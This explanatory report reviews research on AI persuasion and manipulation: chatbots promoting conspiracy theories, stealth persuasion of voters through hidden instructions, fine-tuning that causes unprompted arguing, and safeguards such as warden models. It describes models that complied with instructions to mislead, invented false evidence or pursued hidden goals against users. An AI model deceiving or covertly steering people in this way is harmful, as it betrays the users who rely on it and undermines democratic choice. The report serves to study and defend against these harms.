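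The study shows what assistants would write to vulnerable customers, but not how many customers would follow the advice. Real customers may ask a second question, check the airline's website or just want the refund. The study also always used a goal that conflicted with the model's own recommendation. Deployers will often want to sell something that suits the customer, and in those cases there may be little conflict.

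### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a chatbot can create false beliefs in real people. Across four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model, and rated their belief again. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. The attacking model therefore had a specific belief to target and the information that the person was undecided. A fact-checking model classed 91 per cent of the theories as false.

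The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. It followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, the same rate as the modified version.

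The average effects of arguing for and against a theory did not differ significantly in either experiment. But in the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for one. The supporting arguments seem to have persuaded many people that their theory might be partly true, while the opposing arguments led a smaller number to abandon theirs almost completely.

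In the fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, Costello and colleagues used four newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | Claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
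| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, so people believed it less afterwards. A deployer who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would have needed a different model. A provider could instead retrain its own model, as the researchers did with GPT-4o in the first experiment. Costello and colleagues conclude that if designers told their systems to mislead people, "the models would comply and likely succeed", but this was not true of GPT-5.2 as released.

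Of the three models that complied, Claude had the largest effect and the smallest share of false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the GPT-4o experiments provide similar evidence. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting the theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. GPT-4o raised belief slightly even when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. So a model can mislead people with mostly true statements, as in the example of the advertiser's watch.

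People did not seem to hold the misleading conversations against the AI. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose more after the model argued for a theory than after it argued against one, and they rated its arguments as stronger, possibly because it was encouraging an idea they already found plausible. Across all four experiments, however, excluding conversations where the model did not follow its instructions, people rated the AI slightly better when it argued against the theory.

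People who initially trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction. Frequent AI users changed theirs less, which is some reason to doubt that heavy use alone makes people easier to persuade. Political views made no clear difference.

People's beliefs changed much more than what they were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theory raised it by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, but those increases could be due to chance. An attacker who wanted people to spread a rumour would have had little success, but this might not matter to one who wanted to influence votes in a secret ballot.

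The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, some people heard the model argue for a theory. The researchers then told these people that the model had misled them, and had it correct its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But someone has to know about the attack to correct its effects, and in a real case of stealth persuasion the user might never find out.

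The participants had chosen theories they were unsure about. Someone who firmly believes or rejects a theory may be much harder to persuade. The researchers also measured belief immediately after a single conversation, which participants knew was part of a study. An eight-week field experiment comes closer to Ruth's months of ordinary use.

### Persuasion without an attacker

A company might produce a persuasive model without meaning to. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download and train further, on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims. They first removed every argument written to be deceptive for an earlier study. A shop might train an AI sales assistant on similar material.

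They then gave the model messages from simulated users who disagreed with a claim. The model had no instructions to persuade anyone. For claims about conspiracies, the share of replies in which it tried to persuade the user to accept the claim rose from 23 per cent before the training to 59 per cent after it. The share rose from 59 to 72 per cent for matters of harmless opinion, such as whether fresh juice tastes better than bottled, and from 25 to 33 per cent for claims that would weaken human control of AI. It did not rise for controversial subjects such as abortion, where the model already tried to persuade users in 78 per cent of cases.

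Every training example paired a claim with an argument, so the model may have learned to argue for any claim it is given. That would be a crude habit rather than a hidden aim, but it could still mislead a user who expected a balanced answer.

Only some changes to the model's character seem to produce the attempts. Altering its internal activity while it was running, to make it more malicious, more sycophantic or more inclined to make things up, did not reliably make it more persuasive. Training it on examples of malicious replies did. After that training, the model argued for plainly harmful claims in 82 per cent of cases, compared with none before training and 4 per cent after training on the harmless arguments.

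The simulated users had no beliefs to change, so the study measured how often the model tried to persuade them, not how often it succeeded. It also tested only one small model, and a larger one might respond differently to the same training. But the result matters for deployers, who may train a model to sell running shoes and then let customers ask it about anything. If Ruth mentioned the rent measure to such an assistant, it might argue for one side even though neither the shop nor the provider had any interest in how she voted.

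## How much long use and knowledge of the user add to persuasion

In most of these experiments, the attacker had one conversation with the person and knew little about them. Ruth's provider has six months of her messages. It is a greater danger than a stranger only if its knowledge of her, or her long familiarity with the chatbot, makes the chatbot's arguments more persuasive.

### Arguments fitted to the person

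The best-known evidence that knowing the user helps persuasion comes from a debating experiment. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people debate propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid" against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic information about the participant. The researchers compared each type of debate with debates between two people who had no such information.

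| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +82% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21% | −17% to +77% |
| Person with personal information | −17% | −46% to +27% |

If 40 in 100 people would reach a certain level of agreement after debating another person, these estimates imply that 45 would after debating GPT-4 without personal information, and 55 would after debating GPT-4 with it. Only GPT-4 with personal information was clearly more persuasive than human opponents. The information did not detectably help the humans, perhaps because it is hard to study a profile and argue at the same time. Comparing the first two rows suggests that it multiplied the odds of reaching that level of agreement with GPT-4 by about 1.5. But the ranges overlap considerably, so the true gain could be much smaller.

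A far larger project, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation made models more persuasive, but the gains were small compared with those from using larger models or training them further to persuade. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, the project covered more than 76,000 people, 19 models and over 700 political issues. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. They gave the model each person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with such details and nine facts about the person, and trained a scoring system to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

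The amount of information in a model's replies seemed to matter most for persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in 91,000 conversations and found that the changes to prompts and training that made models more persuasive also tended to increase the number of these claims.

A later set of experiments with 6,923 people supports this explanation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The models were more persuasive, even when the experts chose their subjects, did research beforehand and competed for £1,000 bonuses. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models led the experts by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. After coaching, the experts matched the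 AI only when it was limited to human reply speed and message length.

Other research on tailoring has produced mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reviews one study in which people rated political advertisements matched to their personality as more persuasive than generic ones, and another in which GPT-4's targeted messages were no more persuasive than its good generic ones.

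The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A message can seem more persuasive without changing anyone's mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites charity experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. Results also depend on the generic argument used for comparison, since tailoring adds less when that argument is already good.

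Already knowing about a person also gives a persuader less of an advantage in a conversation. If Ruth tells a chatbot that rent limits worked in her sister's city, the chatbot can answer that point whether or not it has notes about her. Tailoring may therefore matter more in a leaflet or an advertisement, whose writer has to guess her objection in advance.

The topic may also matter. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes earlier work in which messages chosen at random changed opinions on a basic income about as well as messages chosen for their audience. Only the targeted messages clearly changed opinions on an immigration policy.

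Ruth's provider has a long record of the arguments that have worked on her before, and none of these experiments gave the persuader such a record. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues came closest when they gave the model a person's opinion and the reasons for it. Even this quite specific knowledge had only a small benefit, which is some evidence against the idea that a profile greatly increases a persuader's power.

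### What one conversation can do

Even without personal knowledge, an AI system can persuade people in ten minutes. On 7 December 2026 the institute published a summary of its work, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which draws on dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. Faisal reports these results from it:

- In a 2025 experiment with 42,300 British adults, a conversation of about ten minutes moved opinions on political issues by an average of 9.4 points out of 100.
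- Among 14,779 adults in a 2026 study, the share who signed a real petition rose from about 21 to about 40 per cent after one conversation.
- People who had a £1 bonus to keep or give to charity gave an extra 21 pence after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, and an extra 7 pence after talking with professional fundraisers.

The petition and donation results show that the effect extends beyond survey answers to what people do. But the methods that changed opinions most were not always the ones that changed actions most, so a provider that wanted to change actions could not rely on opinion surveys alone to choose a method.

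Older research was less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence that AI and human persuaders differ overall. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that results across the meta-analysis's seven studies varied greatly with the model, the subject, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The newer studies mostly test the strongest models in live conversation, where those models do best.

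The institute acknowledges that most of its participants had agreed to take part and were paid. Its experiments therefore show what happens when someone talks to a persuasive model, but not how often people have such conversations in daily life. To find that out, researchers have to let people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

A familiar chatbot may well persuade better than an unfamiliar one. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model kept summaries of earlier conversations, another had a profile from a questionnaire, and a third had neither. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people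 took advice and disclosed information. The study did not test whether the model could move people towards a chosen opinion.

Velez and colleagues tested that over a longer period. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used the service for four weeks, and could bring a file of their preferences from the chatbot they already used. Over those weeks, their average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

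For the stealth group of 1,422 people, the researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It could raise the subject at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. A control group of 1,106 people used the same service without these instructions. The remaining 632 did too, but in the final survey they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

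Velez and colleagues chose this policy to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it comes up easily in conversations about jobs or money. They also paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The researchers published their main hypotheses and methods before collecting results, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

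| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 (about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in yes-or-no support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets give 95 per cent ranges. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If opinions followed a bell curve, a change of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of 100 people to about 64th place, and a change of 0.034 would move them to about 51st.

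The stealth effect on the opinion scale was barely statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test. The one-point effect on yes-or-no support could easily be zero. It also comes from an analysis the researchers added later, which counted neutral answers as opposition.

The two effects also differ in timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the overt conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many people in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks before being measured. The tenfold difference would probably have been smaller if everyone had been measured after a month.

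### Why it had so little effect

The main obstacle was getting a basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered any mention of it. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60 per cent by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned the policy in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

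When it did so, the sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. People in the stealth group averaged a little over two such conversations each. That works out to roughly 120 words per person over eight weeks, about half of what the other group read in a few minutes.

Low exposure doesn't explain the whole difference, though, since half the words had a tenth of the effect. Velez and colleagues approached this by estimating the effect on people who received at least one argument for the assigned side. The instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, so they divided:

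0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This assumes that the instructions had no effect on people who never received such an argument. The result is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets evidently influences people much less than a discussion of the policy itself.

The effect did not build up over time either. Weekly surveys showed no clear change in any of the seven weeks they covered, and no upward trend. The researchers also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many opportunities the chatbot would find to persuade them. The third of the group with the most predicted opportunities received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. Two conversations are still too few to tell us much about the effect of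 twenty.

People who already trusted the service changed their opinions by 0.060 standard deviations, and the others by 0.021. This difference is consistent with familiarity increasing persuasion, but it could easily be due to chance.

The instructions themselves could change opinions. In separate tests with paid volunteers, single conversations about a basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the service's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, its more advanced one. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to stress the benefits of social media for mental health. The participants' opinions ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than those of people who got a balanced account.

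This pilot resembles Ruth's situation more closely than the main experiment does, because she raises the ballot measure herself. A provider that wanted to mislead her could wait for her to ask about it instead of steering a conversation about curtains toward rents.

Such questions make up a small share of use. In late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own service, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations concerned the midterm elections. That is 0.7 per cent of conversations, but an average of nearly one for every two participants. People who follow politics closely probably started a disproportionate share of these conversations, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

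### Whether users noticed

At the end, the stealth group rated the service 0.13 points higher than the control group did on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that participants noticed even this restrained attempt, and that a company would risk losing customers by trying it.

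But the differences are small. A rise of 0.13 points could mean that 13 people in 100 chose a rating one step higher while the other 87 noticed nothing. Participants also knew when they joined the study that they might see persuasive material, so they had more reason to be suspicious than Ruth does. The stealth group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The overt conversation raised ratings for trying to persuade by 1.55 standard deviations, about twelve times as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion did.

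A provider that argued more often or at greater length would probably change more minds, but more people would notice. The researchers used a model to predict which replies users would like, and it scored the stealthy reply higher than an overtly persuasive one in 67 per cent of pairs.

### How long the effects last

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. In their pilot, the effect of the favourable account of social media fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 three weeks after the first survey. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks, and at about nine weeks it was 0.03, which was not clearly different from zero.

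Other studies find that part of the effect lasts for weeks. In the 2025 experiment with 42,300 people, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change remained a month later, according to Faisal. That would be about 3.4 to 3.9 of the 9.4 points. Noels and colleagues cite experiments in three countries in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences, and some of the shift lasted more than a month.

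Some of the fading may begin before the conversation ends. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a proposition after every message from GPT-5, instead of only before and after the conversation. They sorted 84 people into two groups by how their answers changed over time. Forty-four barely moved, by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 moved by an average of 0.44, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. Few people moved by close to the overall average of about 0.23. However, the sorting method always produces as many groups as the researchers ask for, so there may be no sharp line between people who can be persuaded and people who cannot.

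Moore and colleagues then built simulated people who change their minds step by step. A belief such as "social media are making people stupid" depends on others, such as the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate arguments and identifies which beliefs each one bears on. The program raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs and calculates the effect on the main belief, and the language model writes a reply that reflects the result. Another AI model rated these simulated people 81 out of 100 for resemblance to humans and the real participants 80.

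Ordinary language models playing the same part scored about 64 and were too easily persuaded. This is another reason to be cautious about experiments that use them in place of people, including Qiu and colleagues' simulation of lock-in. A provider could also test its arguments on a more realistic target before trying them on users.

If people change their views early and then drift back, a long campaign would have to keep renewing its effect. The eight-week experiment provides weak evidence of this. The stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the policy within a day of the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week, and 0.034 overall. These groups depended on what people chose to talk about, so they may have differed in other ways.

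### What the experiment did not test

The chatbot in the eight-week experiment chose its arguments based only on which side of the question each person was on. The researchers did not instruct it to search a person's history for a worry, or for a type of argument that had worked before. The large studies of personalisation suggest that such a search would add little persuasion in a single political conversation, but nobody has tested it over months with a real record like Ruth's.

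The chatbot's instructions did not include inventing evidence either. That could matter, because Costello and colleagues found that a model was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate information. Besides giving hidden instructions, a provider could also train the model to persuade or have it search slanted sources.

Findings about political opinions may not apply to other decisions. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested 233 people on financial and emotional choices and found a much larger effect than the field experiment did. However, their participants discussed the decision itself with the manipulative assistant. Someone who asks which watch to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation, which removes the main obstacle to stealth persuasion.

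Ruth also had no earlier view on the questions she asked about her heart. When she asked whether she should give up coffee, she believed the chatbot's answer. Most participants in the experiment already had an opinion on a basic income, and the chatbot argued against that opinion. Only 99 of the 1,422 people in the stealth group were neutral at the start, and even they may have heard the arguments before. An experiment on changing opinions cannot show how easily someone could give a false belief to a person who had no view.

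Finally, twelve weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using one assistant. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes longer studies at the institute in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People who feel attached to a chatbot might give its opinions more weight, or might just give it more opportunities to persuade them. There is little evidence yet for either possibility.

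### One point across an electorate

To see what one percentage point could mean in an election, suppose that 10 million people vote on the rent measure, and that 3 million of them regularly use the same provider's chatbot. If the provider secretly argued for the measure and changed 1 per cent of those users' votes, the measure would gain 30,000 votes and the other side would lose 30,000. The gap between them would change by 60,000 votes, or 0.6 per cent of the total.

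The experiment doesn't quite support that figure, because its chatbot argued with both supporters and opponents. A provider that wanted the measure to pass would gain little from users who already favoured it. If half its users began as supporters, the gain might be closer to 15,000 votes. It could be somewhat larger, because the stealth chatbot was apparently better at arguing for a basic income than against it.

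The estimate is also very uncertain. Applying the experiment's range to all 3 million users gives anything from a loss of 48,000 votes to a gain of 111,000. Results on Velez and colleagues' more precise opinion scale suggest that stealth persuasion probably has some effect, but not that it changes one vote in a hundred. A study with the same design would need roughly 37,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point effect.

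Any gain would also have to last until the vote. If the provider stopped nine weeks beforehand and the effect faded as it did in the social media pilot, fewer than 5,000 of the 30,000 votes would remain. Another company could cancel out the effect by pushing its own users the other way, but it might not be the same size or want to take part. The measure's opponents would also have trouble answering arguments they didn't know anyone was making.

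Tadepalli argues that if AI had superhuman powers of persuasion, its effects should be apparent by now, and finds no evidence of them outside studies. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but adds that its abilities are surprisingly hard to measure. The absence of visible effects counts strongly against very large effects, but less against a one-point shift, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary changes in the polls.

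Campaigns already pay for influence of about this size. Velez and colleagues compare the stealth effect to the effect of political advertisements on how voters see a candidate, which is also small. Noels and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots persuade about as well per person as video advertisements, but that the cost of getting voters to talk to one limits their use. A provider would not have that cost, because people like Ruth already ask it questions, and in the last weeks before an election some of those are about how to vote.

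## Safeguards and what each one protects

To influence Ruth's vote, a provider would have to find out what she believes, slant its answers without her noticing, and escape punishment. There are safeguards against each step, at least on paper. But many of them depend on the provider's own promises, which a provider that meant to deceive her would not keep.

| Safeguard | What it protects | Against a dishonest provider |
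|---|---|---|
| Rewriting questions before sending them | Personal details in the wording | Works if the rewriting happens outside the provider's systems |
| Running a model on the user's own device | The whole conversation | Works for privacy, but the model may still have a slant |
| Processing that the provider cannot read | The conversation while the model answers | Works if outsiders can inspect the software and the hardware is sound |
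| Temporary chats | Old conversations | Fails |
| Sealed Mode, a proposed protected channel | Conversations on sensitive subjects | Its encryption could hold, but its promises would fail |
| A second model that warns the user | Decisions during a conversation | Works only if somebody else runs it |
| An instruction to be accurate | Users of deployers' products | Fails |
| Detectors of manipulation | Users, if auditors act on the results | Work poorly, whoever runs the chatbot |
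| Duties of loyalty, data law and the EU's ban on harmful manipulation | Users' interests, mostly after the event | Apply, but somebody has to find the evidence |
| Warrants | Conversations that the police want | Do not restrain the provider |

### Rewriting the question

The simplest way for users to limit what a provider learns about their beliefs is to tell it less. Dash and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT's memory notes, also built a tool called Attribution Shield to help with this. It predicts the note ChatGPT might write about a question, warns the user if the note would be sensitive, and suggests a more general wording. In one example from the paper, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

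The researchers report that over 94 per cent of the rewritten questions prevented attribution to the user, but the test was easy to pass and covered only about 36 questions. GPT-4o only had to pick whichever wording, the original or the rewrite, connected the content less to the person. It picked the rewrite in 94.4 per cent of cases for one version of the tool and in every case for another. A rewrite could pass this test and still reveal a lot about the user. Two of the researchers judged that about nine in ten rewrites still led to a useful answer.

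Taking "I" out of a question also doesn't hide its topic. When Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which people described themselves, a model could still usually infer their country and gender from the remaining messages. If Ruth's account sent thirty neutral questions about extra heartbeats, the provider could reasonably guess that she was asking about her own heart.

Rewriting might better protect beliefs that show only in Ruth's wording. Her question about whether the measure would "finally" stop rent rises could become "How would the measure affect rents?", which an opponent might also ask. But the tool was trained to remove personal data, and nobody tested whether it also removes such assumptions. It would also have to run on Ruth's device or on a server she trusts, because if the provider ran it, the provider would receive the original question.

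### Keeping the conversation out of reach

Ruth could download a model and run it on her own computer, without sending her questions to anyone. The company that made it would have none of her conversations to sell, leak or hand to a court. A downloaded model also stays the same until she replaces it, which removes Schneider's worry about silent updates. Everyone who downloads it gets the same file, so experts could find its false answers in their own copies. The model might still answer differently depending on how a user writes, but testers could imitate as many kinds of user as they liked.

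In exchange, she would probably get worse answers, because a model small enough for a home computer generally knows less than the ones providers run in data centres. If it searches the web, somebody still receives the search. The model may also have a slant before she downloads it. Chang and colleagues trained a small downloadable model on only about 1,000 harmless arguments, which gave it a habit of arguing for claims.

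A large model can also run in a data centre without the operator being able to read what it processes. Apps normally encrypt a question on its way to the data centre, but the computers there have to decrypt it before the model can use it, and whoever controls those computers can then read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes chips that close this gap by keeping both the user's text and the model encrypted in memory and on the connections between processors. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists what such protected areas, called secure enclaves, are supposed to guarantee:

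- Outsiders, including the operator, cannot read the data inside.
- They cannot tamper with the data or the program.
- The hardware can prove which program is running, so a user's device can check this before it sends anything.

Speed no longer seems to be a serious obstacle. *Conditional Recall* cites a slowdown of at most 7 per cent on an earlier generation of NVIDIA chips, and the Blackwell study found that tuning the software made protected processing almost as fast as ordinary processing. Christakis notes that Apple has offered protected processing to consumers since 2024, and Meta has used it since 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp.

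The hardware's proof identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. The program could send copies of Ruth's questions elsewhere, so somebody independent has to inspect it. The hardware can fail too. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long the chip takes to fetch something from memory.

Privacy also doesn't guarantee honest answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats the privacy of a prompt and the trustworthiness of the output as separate problems. Even if nobody at the company could read what Ruth wrote, the company could use hidden instructions to make the model argue for the rent measure whenever a user seemed undecided. The model would identify those users inside the enclave, with no employee involved. Inspectors could catch this only if their inspection covered the hidden instructions.

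### Temporary chats and Sealed Mode

Temporary chats need no new hardware, and most large services offer them. According to Christakis, they generally keep a conversation out of the user's history, out of memory and out of training. The company still keeps a copy for a while to maintain security and investigate abuse. xAI, for example, says it deletes Grok's private chats within about 30 days, unless it needs them for legal or safety reasons. Ruth cannot check any of this, because her history would look just as empty if the company kept the chat for years.

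Christakis calls this promise-based privacy and argues that the most sensitive conversations need constraints instead. His proposed Sealed Mode would be a clearly labelled part of a chatbot, perhaps for health, with these rules:

- The provider does not train on the conversations or use them for advertising.
- Staff do not read random samples. They see a conversation only in defined, exceptional cases, and a log records each one.
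- The provider deletes conversations quickly and stores them apart from everything else, in encrypted form.
- If the user agrees, the chatbot keeps a health profile that it uses nowhere else, and the user can view or delete it at any time.

One objection to a sealed channel is that people would use it to hide abuse. Christakis would have the channel refuse requests unrelated to its subject and would keep automated checks for emergencies such as an imminent risk of self-harm. For oversight, he considers company declarations, technical standards and official certification. Declarations would be the quickest to introduce and the hardest to verify.

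No company has tested the whole package, and Christakis says his recommendations need testing. Sorting conversations by subject would cause trouble for someone like Ruth. A sealed health channel might classify her October question about the candidates and her insurance as political and refuse it. If she then asked it in the ordinary chat, the provider would record both her diagnosis and her interest in the election.

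### What a tutor needs to know

A tutor who doesn't know where a pupil goes wrong has to explain everything. Similarly, a chatbot with no record of Ruth's heart condition will give her the same advice on running as it would give a healthy person, unless she describes the condition each time, which takes effort and discloses it again.

The conflict is sharper when the information to protect is a belief. Suppose Ruth wrongly thinks that every extra beat damages her heart. The chatbot can correct her only if her messages reveal this belief, and a privacy tool is designed to prevent that kind of exposure.

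Dash and colleagues offer some evidence that removing earlier conversation and rewriting questions can do little harm to the answers. They compared ChatGPT's original answers with its answers to the same questions without the earlier conversation, and with its answers to the rewritten questions. Both sets resembled the originals to a similar degree, and the researchers concluded that neither change affected the answers much. But they had chosen questions that did not require replaying a whole conversation, and missing context should matter least for those. Losing the earlier conversation would matter more to a pupil halfway through a course on probability.

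A teacher also needs much less information than a provider stores. The health profile in Sealed Mode might hold an age range, conditions, medicines and allergies, which is enough to make advice on running safer and doesn't include how Ruth votes. A maths tutor could keep a list of a pupil's typical mistakes and discard the conversations. If knowing a person makes persuasion only slightly more effective, as the largest experiments suggest, these measures will protect Ruth more from leaks, lawsuits and unwelcome advertisements than from persuasion.

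### Warnings during the conversation

Other safeguards are meant to keep a chatbot from succeeding if it tries to steer its user. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model, called a warden, that reads the conversation and privately warns the user. The 120 participants each made four decisions with help from an AI adviser: whom to hire, how much of their computer to open to a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. Some participants also had a warden, which could send them a note after each of the adviser's messages but could not block or change anything.

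AI advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden model and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The warden cut their success rate by 45 percentage points on the investment, 39 on file access and 38 on the board meeting. The rate also fell by 19 points on hiring, but that drop could be due to chance. The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser, so a user may not need the best available model for protection.

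The warden also raised false alarms. When the adviser was honest, the share of participants who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower with a warden. In the hiring task, the warden wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it made some people too cautious about a fund with a good expected return. The loss was less clear for file access, where people who hesitated usually offered a sensible alternative, such as uploading a single file.

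Whether a warden does more good than harm therefore depends on how often advisers are dishonest. Suppose that preventing a manipulated decision is worth as much as spoiling a good one costs, and let m be the share of conversations with a hidden goal. The benefits and costs balance when

35.0 × m = 8.6 × (1 − m), which gives m ≈ 0.20.

On these figures, a warden does more good than harm only if at least one in five of the conversations it watches is manipulative. In the experiment, half were. The share is presumably far lower in ordinary use, so a warden that was always on might do net harm, unless the manipulated decisions were much more harmful than the ones the warden spoiled. Ruth would do better to switch it on only when somebody might profit from her choice, such as when she asks which watch to buy.

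The study does not show why the warden worked. The warden's advice may have helped, or its presence alone may have put people on guard. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings. Its 488 participants asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, adapted from the one in PUPPET. After the third reply, about half saw a notice that the assistant could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure, and users could open the reply to see the phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve. These people's beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the assistant's aim than the others' did. In earlier interviews, one participant said the assistant "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and that the tags made this clearer.

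The tags were accurate because the researchers made the manipulative assistant choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. No real attacker would label its own tactics. Two researchers who tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

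The experiment shows that people can resist manipulation when someone correctly points it out, but it doesn't show who could do this. Everyone who saw the warnings was talking to a manipulative assistant, so the experiment also can't show how much the same warnings would damage trust in an honest assistant.

A provider that meant to manipulate Ruth could easily set its own warden to ignore the attempt, so she would need one from another company, which would then read everything she wrote. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running the warden on the user's device, which seems feasible if weaker models are good enough. But participants in their study had the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds in front of them, so they could recheck the facts after a warning. Ruth has no such information about her tablets, and a warden could alert her that something important was missing only if it had information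 she lacked.

### Telling the model to be accurate

A provider can also instruct its model to say only what is true. Costello and colleagues tried this in their third conspiracy experiment, which had 818 participants. They again told GPT-4o to argue for or against a theory the participant felt unsure about, but added that its arguments must always be accurate and truthful.

| | Ordinary GPT-4o | GPT-4o told to be accurate |
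|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
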